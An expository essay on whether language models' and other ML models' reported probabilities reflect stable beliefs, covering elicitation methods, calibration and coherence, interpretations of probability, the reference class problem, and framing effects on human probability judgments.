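# Whether a machine learning model's reported probabilities express a stable belief

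## What is a reported probability, and what would make it a belief?

Many machine learning systems answer a question with a probability. A medical risk model gives a patient's chance of having kidney disease, a chess engine gives White's chance of winning, and a language model (a program that continues a text one token, or word-piece, at a time) will give a chance for almost any event a user can describe. Users tend to read these numbers as they would a doctor's or a weather forecaster's, as statements of how confident the source is. This assumes that the source had some degree of confidence before anyone asked. For language models, that assumption is open to doubt because the number can depend on how the user obtains it.

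Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the European Central Bank will lower its main interest rate at its next meeting. She asks one language model repeatedly in one afternoon, giving it the same background facts each time. The figures are illustrative.

| What the analyst does | Number she gets |
|---|---|
| Asks for "Yes" or "No" and reads the probability of the token "Yes" | 0.56 |
| Reads the same output, but counts every token that means yes or no and ignores the rest | 0.75 |
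| Asks 100 times and counts the answers that come out as "Yes" | 0.82 |
| Asks for a probability in writing | 0.70 |
| Trains a small classifier to read the answer from the model's internal activations | 0.64 |

Researchers use all of these procedures, so "the model's probability" could mean any of the five results. An elicitation is the procedure that produces a probability, including the wording of the question and the surrounding text.

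### Ways of getting a number

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "ill" and "not ill". Its last layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total over all classes, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. Language models end with the same step, but their classes are the tokens of the vocabulary. Keeling and Street (2024) stress in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that the user also controls the temperature, a number by which softmax first divides every score. If "Yes" and "No" were the only tokens and "Yes" scored higher by 1, "Yes" would get a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2. The model's trained weights are the same in all three cases. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in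 training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice.

A risk model's output refers to the event of interest, which its designers fixed in advance. Users cannot reword the question, although two clinics may record the same patient differently. A language model's token probabilities refer to text. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) formalizes the need for a rule that maps these observable probabilities over token sequences onto the distribution the user wants, which is over states of the world.

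Keeling and Street consider the obvious candidates for such a rule. In the interest rate example, suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.56, other affirmative tokens ("yes", "sure", "absolutely") 0.04, and "No" and its equivalents 0.20. Words such as "probably" and "unsure" share 0.15, and irrelevant tokens the remaining 0.05. The simplest rule is to take 0.56 as the model's credence, but this ignores the other ways of saying yes. Including them gives 0.60, but the probabilities for yes and no then sum to only 0.80. Dividing 0.60 by 0.80 gives 0.75, the figure in the second row of the table. This still discards "probably", which expresses a reasonable attitude to the question, and there is no obvious way to combine a 15% chance of such hedging words with a 56% chance of "Yes" into one degree of confidence. Opening the question with "Is it true that..." would also change the initial distribution.

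The probability of a whole sentence is worse for this purpose. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) explains that it measures how probable a string is, and that it falls with length. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each give 0.000014, whether or not the sentence is true. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) instead take the geometric mean over the tokens, which would give 0.8 here. Their main concern is that the token probability of one fixed answer varies with the text before it, and no averaging removes this dependence. A bare question and a prompt that also requests a confidence score are therefore different measurements.

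Some procedures measure a model's probability after it has written some text. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) compares three procedures for one yes/no question: the probability of "YES", rescaled against "NO", at the first token; the same probability after the model has written two to four sentences of reasoning; and a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes before any verdict. In the second procedure, the probability is conditional on the reasoning the model has just written, which may differ in another run.

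An experimenter can estimate a model's confidence by running it repeatedly and counting its answers instead of reading its probabilities. If 95 of 100 runs name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, the experimenter infers a confidence of about 95%. This estimate also depends on the settings. Under top-p sampling, the program draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. With a threshold of 0.5, the analyst's "Yes" at 0.56 would be the only candidate, so a one-word answer would be "Yes" every time.

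Variation between samples also differs in principle from uncertainty about the world, because it comes from the random choice of tokens, as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They call the assumption that the two are equal "sampling faithfulness". This assumption can fail even for an ideal reasoner. Someone who is 60% confident of a rate cut, must answer yes or no, and is rewarded only for a correct answer should say yes every time if asked 100 times.

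The most direct way to get a probability from a model is to ask it to write one. Kim and Kang's prompt tells the model to answer the question and to add, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely that answer is to be right. For forecasting questions, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses a scale from 1, "extremely unlikely", to 10, "extremely likely", and converts the result. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes a variant in which the model writes five candidate probabilities with weights that sum to 1, and the experimenter takes the weighted mean. The written number is sampled, so a single answer is only one of several the model could have given. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a method that avoids this by stopping the model after "0." and reading the probabilities of the ten possible next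 digits, each standing for the middle of its range. If 6, 7 and 8 have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected confidence is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.74, although the most likely digit is 7.

The last row of the table uses a probe. The experimenter runs the model on many statements known to be true or false, records the activations (the numbers that pass between the network's layers) and trains a small classifier to predict truth from them. The probe then returns a number for a new statement, and this number does not appear in the model's output. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the approach to several papers from 2023. A probe's output depends on its own training examples as well as on the model. This is a greater concern when a second model is trained to predict when the first is right,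 a method that *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists as common.

### Credence, coherence and accuracy

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is 80% confident that something is true and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. A credence belongs to someone, and it concerns a statement's meaning rather than its wording. A model's reported probability expresses a credence only if the model has some value for the event itself and the report depends on that value. Philosophers disagree about what else belief requires.

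Credences are coherent when they obey the rules of probability, so that one distribution could produce them all. No credence can be negative, the credences in a full set of exclusive possibilities must sum to 1, and the credence in a compound statement must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities it covers. If the analyst gives 0.70 to a cut, 0.25 to no change and 0.05 to a rise, she must give 0.30 to "the bank will not cut". The encyclopedia's example of a violation is a credence of 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation, which sum to 1.05. Anyone who bought bets at both prices would lose money whatever happened, which is called a Dutch book.

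Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid defines it with the example of a forecaster for whom, in the long run, 30 percent of the events assigned a probability of 30 percent happen. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. The score comes from a paper on weather forecasts, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier's version also counts the error on "no rain", which doubles every value and gives a range from 0 to 2. In his example of ten forecasts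 with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scores 0.19, against 0.42 for someone who forecasts a 0.3 chance of rain every time. If only the error on rain is counted, these scores become 0.095 and 0.21.

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating anything other than their real estimate. Under his score, a forecaster who has credence q and states p should expect a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. With a credence of 0.7, she should expect a penalty of 0.21 if she states 0.7 and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 1.

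The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while 0.8 has 1.39 and 0.2 has −1.39. The same change in probability produces a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) uses log-odds to compare a model's answers because a move from 1% to 2% then counts as much as one from 33% to 50%, since both change the log-odds by about 0.7.

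Coherence does not make a forecaster accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and dry weather 0.1 on each of ten days, and only one day is wet. Her probabilities sum to 1 every day, yet her Brier score is 0.73, far worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 0.5 throughout. Dawid proves that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated, so this forecaster would expect that too, mistakenly.

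A forecaster can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose someone judges two statements each morning for twenty days, "it will rain" and "it will stay dry".

| Days | Days with rain | Probability of rain | Probability of dry weather | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 11 to 20 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Seven of the ten statements given a probability of 0.7 were true, as were three of the ten given 0.3. Of the twenty given 0.5, ten were true, made up of three of the dry-weather statements from the first ten days and seven of the rain statements from the last ten. The probabilities are therefore perfectly calibrated, even though those for rain and dry weather don't add up to 1 on any day.

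Matta and colleagues note that a system is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if it attaches its average accuracy on that set to every answer, even though the number does not depend on the question. On the subset that the system answered wrongly, the same number is badly miscalibrated. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a system holds a belief about each case.

### Three hypotheses

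*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) distinguishes between the probability an experimenter elicits from a model and the subjective belief the model might be acting on, and asks whether the two could be the same. The stable-credence hypothesis is that the model holds one probability for the event, which it both acts on and reports.

According to the construction hypothesis, there is no such value. Each prompt starts a new computation, and the resulting number depends not only on the facts but also on the wording, the answer format and the text already written.

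The noisy-report hypothesis lies between them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) model a belief as a latent variable, a quantity that can't be observed directly and that any one output reflects "only noisily". They give a model 16 different requests about the same event and infer the single value that best accounts for the answers. In their equations, written probabilities scatter around the latent value. If that value is 0.7 and the precision setting is 20, the written probabilities would average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Reports may also be systematically biased, for instance if a model tends to agree with whatever statement it receives.

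| Hypothesis | Same question asked twice | Same event in other words | Related events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable credence | Same number, apart from rounding | Same number | Coherent numbers |
| Construction | Same spread of answers, because the text is the same | Shifts that no single value per event explains | No general reason for coherence |
| Noisy report | Scatter around one value | Scatter, plus shifts that recur from event to event | Incoherent as stated, coherent once corrected |

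Repeating a question word for word is a poor test, because the same weights, text and settings give the same token probabilities. A close match between two runs is therefore expected under all three hypotheses. Rewording the question is more informative. An experimenter can reduce random scatter by averaging over several wordings, and can correct a systematic distortion by estimating it on one set of events and removing it from another. If the disagreements differ from event to event and remain after both corrections, it becomes hard to defend the claim that the answers reflect a single hidden value.

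Questions about related events test more, but their results are harder to interpret. Suppose a model holds coherent beliefs of 0.8 for a rate cut and 0.2 for no cut, but a tendency to agree adds 0.3 to the log-odds of every report. It would report 0.84 and 0.25, which sum to about 1.1. Matta and colleagues make the general point that a violation of the probability rules refutes only the combination of two claims, that the underlying beliefs are coherent and that the measurement reflects them faithfully. Potash therefore asks some questions in three wordings and separates the disagreement that changes with the wording from the part that persists. He then divides the persistent part into a shift common to all items, which a systematic distortion in reporting would produce, and variation between items, which such a distortion would not explain.

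Agreement between answers is also ambiguous. A process that competently works out each answer afresh from the same facts would also give nearly equal probabilities for equivalent questions and nearly coherent ones for related events. Consistent answers are therefore stronger evidence against careless construction than against construction in general. The comparison also assumes that both questions concern the same event and give the same information, since a rewording that reveals a relevant fact should change even a perfectly consistent forecaster's answer.

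## Is the probability a fact about the world or about what is known?

Suppose the European Central Bank's council voted this morning and will announce its decision this afternoon. The analyst's model still gives a rate cut a probability of 0.70. The council has already decided, so 0.70 can't describe the decision, although it may be a sensible summary of what an outsider can know. What probabilities are about determines whether a model's number can be correct for a single event, and whether two different numbers for that event can both be correct.

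### Degrees of belief, frequencies and chances

In one tradition, a probability describes a state of knowledge. Pierre-Simon Laplace, writing in the early nineteenth century, believed that fixed laws determine every event. In his view, a mind that knew the laws and the position of every particle would not need probabilities, and people use them only because they know less. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied probability to the bets a person would accept. Someone who would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth one euro if the bank cuts its rate has a credence of 0.7 in a cut. De Finetti required only that a person's credences be coherent, so two people could see the same evidence, hold credences of 0.7 and 0.2, and both be rational. The physicist Edwin Jaynes disagreed and thought that reasoners with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Kyburg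 (2013) similarly holds in *Objective Probability* that what a body of evidence makes probable is as objective as what a set of premises implies.

The other tradition locates probabilities in the world. Frequentists identify a probability with the proportion of cases in a group that have some property, or with the proportion that an endless series of trials would approach. That proportion doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge. However, as Kyburg notes, a frequency belongs to a class of events, such as coin tosses, and the next toss on its own has no frequency.

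Karl Popper proposed instead that a probability is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. A propensity can belong to a single toss. *The propensity theory* (2007) names two problems with this idea: the reference class, which affects most interpretations, and inverse probabilities. The second arises because a disease tends to produce a positive test, but a positive test does not tend to produce the disease. Doctors nevertheless need the probability of the disease given the test, which is what a diagnostic model reports.

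Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, accepts both credences and objective chances. On his account, a single event has a chance at a particular time, regardless of what anyone believes about it or whether similar events exist. Chance therefore differs from frequency. Each of ten tosses of a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, but the chance of exactly five heads is only about 25%. Chances also change as events unfold. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses each turn by tossing a coin. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% when she enters, 26% at 11:30 after some unlucky turns, 78% at 11:45, and 100% from 11:49, when she arrives.

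### A covered coin, a digit of pi and an atom

Three cases separate these views.

| Statement | Reasonable credence | Frequency in an obvious group | Chance now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin, already tossed and covered, shows heads | 0.5 | About half of all tosses | 0 or 1 |
| A digit of pi that nobody has computed is a 7 | 0.1 | About a tenth of the known digits | 0 or 1, if it has a chance at all |
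| A tritium atom will decay within a year | 0.055 | About 5.5% of tritium atoms | 0.055 |

Lewis writes of the first case that "What's past is no longer chancy". The chance of heads was 0.5 before the toss and is now 0 or 1. Someone who has not looked should still have a credence of 0.5, while someone who has lifted the cover should have a credence of 0 or 1. Neither is making a mistake, because they know different things. When a user asks about an event after a language model's training data ends, the model is in the same position as the person who has not looked.

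The digit of pi had no chance of being different, yet a credence of 0.1 seems reasonable for someone who cannot calculate it. This conflicts with the standard mathematics of credence. Lewis treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Mathematical facts are the same in every world, so "this digit is 7" is true in all of them or in none, and a coherent credence in it must be 1 or 0. The rules of probability therefore require certainty about every mathematical truth, which no reasoner with limited computing power can achieve. The same problem arises for whether White can force a win from a given chess position.

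Radioactive decay is the best case for objective chance. Tritium has a half-life of about 12.3 years, so each atom has a 5.5% chance of decaying within a year. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, no further measurement of the atom would improve that prediction. Lewis can say that physicists agree on the number because it is a fact about the atom, while a follower of Laplace must say that they agree because they all lack the same information. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out that the question is unsettled in physics, since some deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics make the same predictions as indeterministic ones.

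### How a known chance should guide credence

Lewis connects the two concepts with a rule called the Principal Principle:

C(A | XE) = x

Here C is any reasonable initial credence function, which gives the credences someone could reasonably have before receiving any evidence. A is a statement, such as "the coin will fall heads". X is the statement that the chance of A at time t equals x, and E is any further evidence admissible at t. In words, someone who is certain that the chance of heads is x, and has no inadmissible evidence, should have a credence of x in heads.

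Evidence is admissible if it bears on A only through A's chance. Lewis describes a person who is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of heads, then learns that its centre of mass is off-centre and that it fell heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. As long as she stays certain about the chance, her credence in heads should stay at 50%, because past tosses are relevant only as evidence of the chance. Lewis concedes that it may be unreasonable to stay so certain. If a fairly reliable witness who saw the coin land reports heads, her credence should move close to 100%. That report is inadmissible because it bears directly on the result.

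Lewis does not define admissibility but suggests that history up to time t and information about how chances depend on history generally qualify. Some statements about later chances don't. For example, a visitor who learns at 11:00 that her chance of reaching the centre will have fallen to 26% by 11:30 has learned that her first turns will go badly. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, objects that the content of the principle depends on what counts as admissible, which philosophers do not agree on.

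The principle also covers people who are unsure of the chance. Lewis describes someone who has a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be the weighted average, 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62, even though she is certain that the chance is not 62%. A reported probability can therefore be a good credence even if it matches no value that the chance could have.

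### What training by log loss aims at

Most models that output probabilities learn by minimizing log loss. For each training case, the penalty is −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If an event happens, the penalty is 0.11 for a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a model that gave it 0.1.

Let x be the input, for example a patient's age and blood pressure, and let y be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Consider all the cases that share the same x, and let q be the fraction of them with y = 1. If the model outputs p for this input, its average loss on these cases is

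L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The derivative with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is zero when p = q, negative below q and positive above it, so the loss is smallest at p = q. If 30% of the patients with this x are ill, the average loss is 0.611 for an output of 0.3, 0.693 for 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.1. So the best output for an input is the frequency of the outcome among cases that share that input. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) states the same result for the Brier score and notes that it holds for every proper scoring rule, a class of penalties that includes log loss.

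For a language model, x is the preceding text and the outcomes are the possible next tokens. In pretraining, the target probability of "Yes" after a question is the frequency with which "Yes" follows that text in the training distribution. When the training texts come from many kinds of source, this frequency is also a Bayesian average over the sources, weighted by their posterior probabilities given the preceding text. It describes what people write, so it reflects how often central banks cut rates only to the extent that people write accurately about rate cuts.

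The target is not the chance of the single case either. Patients with the same recorded age and blood pressure may differ in ways that nobody recorded, and a frequency of 30% could come from a group in which every patient had a 30% chance of falling ill or from one in which 30% were certain to. Roth and colleagues make this point with a forecaster who knows only the date. In one world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In another, God picked half the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. Nobody could use a record of wet and dry days to tell which world they were in. Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, concludes more generally that, under some basic assumptions, a machine can learn true objective probabilities only if it can observe them directly, roughly by computing them as frequencies in the true population.

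Achieving the minimum loss doesn't give a model a credence, since a printed table that lists the illness rate for every combination of age and blood pressure would achieve it too. Höltgen makes a similar point about a simple machine that nobody would think has degrees of belief, even though it takes measurements, computes probabilities and acts on them. The table makes no judgment about what else is known, whereas a doctor who reads 30% in it has to judge that she knows nothing else relevant about the patient before she adopts that number as her credence.

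The loss is also computed separately for each input. "Will the bank cut its rate?" and "Will the bank leave its rate unchanged or raise it?" are different texts, so each has its own target. Log loss does not require the frequency of "Yes" after the first question to match the frequency of "No" after the second. A model could reach the minimum on both and still give probabilities that are incoherent as statements about the bank.

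### Individual probabilities and the choice of group

An individual probability concerns an event that happens only once, such as Alice's death within the next 12 months. Roth and colleagues describe how an insurer might estimate it. The insurer chooses a reference class, a group of similar cases, and uses the proportion of that group who died within a year. But Alice belongs to many groups. Women of her age with high blood pressure may have one death rate, and people of her weight and occupation another. If the insurer tries to match everything known about Alice, the group contains nobody else. The reference class problem is that the insurer must choose between groups that yield different probabilities.

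Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of those present were Boy Scouts, and 9 of them paid. Three were Canadians, and 2 of them paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he did not pay is 0.99 if he is treated as one of the crowd, 0.1 as a scout and 0.33 as a Canadian. (If the counts are exact, they in fact prove that he paid, because 9 scouts and 2 Canadians make 11 payers unless one person belongs to both groups. The example needs the figures to be estimates.)

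One common rule is to use the narrowest group for which statistics exist. Kyburg states a version in which information about a smaller group overrides conflicting information about a larger group that contains it. This rules out the figure of 0.99, since the scouts are part of the crowd. It does not settle the conflict between scouts and Canadians, because neither group contains the other, and Kyburg's simplest version then gives no probability. A second version allows imprecise probabilities, expressed as ranges, but the range it gives for Alfred is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

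*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the problem remains even if an individual probability is a credence and not a feature of Alfred, because people still have to decide which objective facts should constrain the credence. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of every major interpretation of probability face the problem, including subjectivist ones. De Finetti's view avoids it because it permits any coherent credence. Hájek considers accounts that avoid the problem "no-theory" theories, which leave it unclear why anyone should rely on probabilities when making decisions.

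Calibration does not settle whether a probability is a fact about the world or about what is known. Suppose 30 of a clinic's 100 patients turn out to have a disease. Model A gives every patient a probability of 30%. Model B uses a blood test and gives 10% to the 50 patients with a low result and 50% to the 50 with a high result.

| Group | Patients | Ill | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
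| Low blood result | 50 | 5 | 30% | 10% |
| High blood result | 50 | 25 | 30% | 50% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Of the 100 patients to whom A gave 30%, 30 were ill. Of the patients to whom B gave 10%, 10% were ill, and of those to whom it gave 50%, 50% were ill. A patient with a low blood result has a 30% probability of illness according to A and 10% according to B, and neither number is a miscalculation. B is more useful and has a better Brier score (0.17 against 0.21, where lower is better), but that is no reason to regard 10% as the patient's real probability, because a further test might divide the group again.

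### Using disagreement to correct two models

Roth and colleagues show that if two models disagree widely, at least one of them can be improved. Their argument starts with the cases where the models' outputs differ by more than some margin ε, which make up a share α of the population. These cases fall into two groups, those where the first model's output is higher and those where the second's is higher. At least one group contains at least α/2 of the population. Within that group, the models' average outputs differ by at least ε, so the actual rate of the outcome must be at least ε/2 away from one of them. Anyone with enough data can measure this rate and find out which model is wrong.

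The procedure then corrects that model by shifting all its outputs in this group by the error. If the group makes up a share μ of the population and the error is Δ, this lowers the model's Brier score by exactly μΔ², which is at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8. The published procedure rounds the corrections, which halves this minimum. The process repeats until the two models differ by more than ε on less than a chosen share of the population. It must eventually stop because each correction lowers a Brier score by at least the minimum, and a Brier score can't fall below zero.

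When applied to models A and B with a margin of 10 points, the procedure turns A into B. A's output is 20 points too high for patients with a low blood result and 20 points too low for the others. Two corrections remove both errors.

The case is harder when two models are equally accurate. Suppose model C uses a scan instead of the blood test and, like B, gives half of the patients 10% and the other half 50%. Suppose also that the proportions below hold in a large population, so they are not accidents of a small sample.

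| Blood result | Scan result | Patients | Ill | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 25 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Low | High | 25 | 4 | 10% | 50% |
| High | Low | 25 | 4 | 50% | 10% |
| High | High | 25 | 21 | 50% | 50% |

B and C are both calibrated and have the same Brier score of 0.17, yet they differ by 40 points on half of the patients. With a margin of 20 points, the procedure starts with patients who have a high blood result and a low scan. Only 16% of them are ill, so B's prediction of 50% is 34 points too high. Correcting it lowers B's Brier score by 0.25 × 0.34² = 0.029, to 0.141. The same correction to C, for patients with a low blood result and a high scan, lowers C's Brier score by the same amount. The models now differ by at most 6 points, so the procedure stops.

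The two models now agree, but both still give a 50% probability of illness to patients with two high results, and 84% of those patients are ill. The procedure never examined this group because the models never disagreed about it. Roth and colleagues state explicitly that their procedure guarantees agreement but not truth, although every correction reduces the error.

The method also needs outcomes that neither model saw in training. When α and ε are both 0.1, the main term in the required sample size is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for estimating the rate in a single group that makes up a tenth of the population. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The required sample size doesn't grow with the complexity of the models. But the corrected model may be of a different type from the original, so a developer who insists on a small decision tree, for example, can still face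 several equally good trees that disagree.

Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, one of the 1% for whom the corrected models still give different probabilities. They can't tell him his true probability. They suggest that, because such cases are few, an institution could refer them to a panel of experts or use the more favourable number. Roth and Tolbert therefore claim to resolve the problem only "at scale", for predictions about many people, and leave it unresolved for a single person.

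The argument doesn't depend on where the two sets of outputs come from, so it also applies to one language model under two wordings. If an experimenter asks the model many questions with known answers in both wordings, and its probabilities often differ widely between them, at least one set of probabilities can be improved. The test would show which set fits the known answers better, but not whether the model holds a belief that one wording distorts or has no belief at all.

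### Probabilities as the outputs of prediction methods

Höltgen proposes that every probability, including the supposedly objective ones, is the output of a prediction method. A method consists of an abstraction, which selects some features of a situation and ignores the rest, and a predictor, which turns those features into a number. A gambler who gives each face of a 20-sided die a probability of 1/20 has ignored everything about the die except its symmetry. The doctors who told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer presumably described her as a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Höltgen thinks she could rightly call this her own risk, as long as she understood it as relative to a method and not as a property the doctors had discovered in her.

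On this view, a probability is meant to help predict how many events in a set will happen. Höltgen calls predictions calibrated on a set if they sum to that number, and shows that suitably calibrated predictions let people foresee the total result of their decisions. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 unit and getting wet without one is a loss of 3. The expected losses are equal when the probability of rain is 0.25. If the forecasts are calibrated at every stated value, and someone carries an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 0.25, no other threshold would give a lower total loss. This is true even if the weather is fully determined in advance.

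The proposal suits machine learning because it explains how a model's output can be useful without being either a chance or a belief. It works less well for single decisions. Suppose a second hospital also considers family history and tells the same patient that her risk is 60%, and that both hospitals' methods are calibrated on their own groups. Höltgen denies that this is a real problem, since people can choose the method they expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about. But the patient cares about one operation, and Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few high-stakes choices. For such cases Höltgen argues only that a method with a good record is somewhat more likely to do well again, which doesn't help her choose between two methods with equally good records. Hájek's complaint about accounts that avoid the reference class problem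 therefore applies in part, because Höltgen's account justifies using probabilities to guide a long series of decisions much better than it justifies using one to guide a single decision like hers.

Lewis would raise a different objection, that a tritium atom has its chance of decaying whether or not anyone has a method for predicting it. Höltgen replies that such probabilities seem objective because they stay the same when people learn more. This dispute matters little for the questions that users put to risk models and language models, because further information would nearly always change the probability.

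### Uncertainty from chance and from ignorance

Researchers often divide uncertainty into an aleatory part, which comes from chance, and an epistemic part, which comes from ignorance. In machine learning, the aleatory part is usually whatever would remain if the model had unlimited training data with the same features, so it depends on which features the model has. For the clinic's patients, the best possible Brier score is 0.21 with no test, 0.17 with the blood test, and 0.11 with both the blood test and the scan. A developer who has only the blood test would describe 0.17 as irreducible, but adding the scan would reduce it without changing anything about the patients or the disease.

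Gambling devices show the same dependence. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted where a roulette ball would land better than the usual odds do, and, as Höltgen recounts, used it successfully in casinos. Part of what other players put down to chance was ignorance that Thorp and Shannon could reduce by measurement. Similarly, Kyburg says that detailed data on a coin toss would allow predictions that are right more than half of the time, but that this is no reason to abandon a probability of one half when the data are missing.

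A single probability can express either kind of uncertainty. Someone should give heads a probability of 0.5 both for a coin she knows is fair and for a coin whose bias she knows nothing about. If she then sees each coin land heads in 86 of 100 tosses, she should stay at 0.5 for the fair coin, as the Principal Principle requires. For the other coin, she should move to about 0.85 if she began by treating every possible bias as equally likely.

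## When should a different question get a different probability?

Coin tosses can justify a new probability because they are evidence. The wording of a question can also provide evidence, or it can change which event the question is about. Different probabilities for two questions are therefore inconsistent only if both questions are about the same event and convey the same information.

Höltgen describes a prediction as a function of two arguments: an event and a description of the situation. A new question can change either argument or neither.

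| What changes | First question | Second question | What consistency requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Will the bank cut its rate at its next meeting? | Inflation fell sharply last month. Will the bank cut its rate at its next meeting? | The second answer is the probability of a cut given the news |
| The event | Will the bank cut its rate at its next meeting? | Will the bank cut its rate at either of its next two meetings? | The second answer is at least as high |
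| Only the description | Will the bank cut its rate at its next meeting? | Will the bank's next meeting end with a lower rate? | The answers are equal |

Extensionality requires that two descriptions of the same event get the same probability, so giving different probabilities to different events doesn't violate it. But it can be hard to notice that the event has changed. Höltgen points out that a rain forecast depends on how much rain counts as "no rain", so two weather services with different limits can publish different probabilities without disagreeing about the weather. A question can also change how the situation is described, for example by giving a patient's age instead of her genes, which is how the reference class problem arises.

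Sometimes being asked a question is evidence about its answer. Suppose the analyst gives a half-point cut a probability of 5%. A colleague who has just read the bank's announcement asks her, "How likely do you think a half-point cut is?" If the colleague would ask this 60% of the time after a half-point cut and 10% of the time otherwise, the analyst's new probability should be (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24. If a computer had drawn the same question at random from a list, her probability should stay at 5%.

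A respondent may also not know that two descriptions refer to the same event. If Ajax won the league last year, "Will Ajax win?" and "Will last year's champions win?" are about the same team, but someone who has forgotten last year's result can reasonably give them different probabilities. A fair test of extensionality therefore needs descriptions that are clearly equivalent to anyone who understands the words.

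### How descriptions change people's judgments

People often break extensionality. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events, which they call hypotheses, and not to the events themselves. Each hypothesis A has some support s(A), roughly the strength of the evidence a person finds for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

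P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a hypothesis means listing possibilities it covers, which usually raises its support. Suppose "death from natural causes" has a support of 6 and "death from unnatural causes" a support of 2. The judged probability of a natural death is then 6/8 = 0.75. If "heart disease", "cancer" and "another natural cause" have supports of 4, 3 and 3, the unpacked description has a support of 10 and a judged probability of 10/12 = 0.83. Unpacking the unnatural causes instead would lower the judged probability of a natural death. The theory predicts that the judged probabilities of two competing hypotheses sum to 1 with or without unpacking, because they share a denominator. It predicts a total above 1 when people judge three or more alternatives separately, each against an unspecified remainder.

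In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested these predictions on doctors and medical students. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford and told them she had only one condition. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" got an average of 50% on the short list, while the three added conditions and "none of the above" together got 69% on the long one. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

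The long list may have reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked. Memory is a less plausible explanation for the second experiment, in which 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man admitted with a heart attack. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one of four outcomes to judge. The average probabilities were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for surviving the stay but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These sum to 164%. No physician contradicted himself or herself, since each judged only one outcome, but the averages would have summed to about 100% if the physicians' judgments had been coherent.

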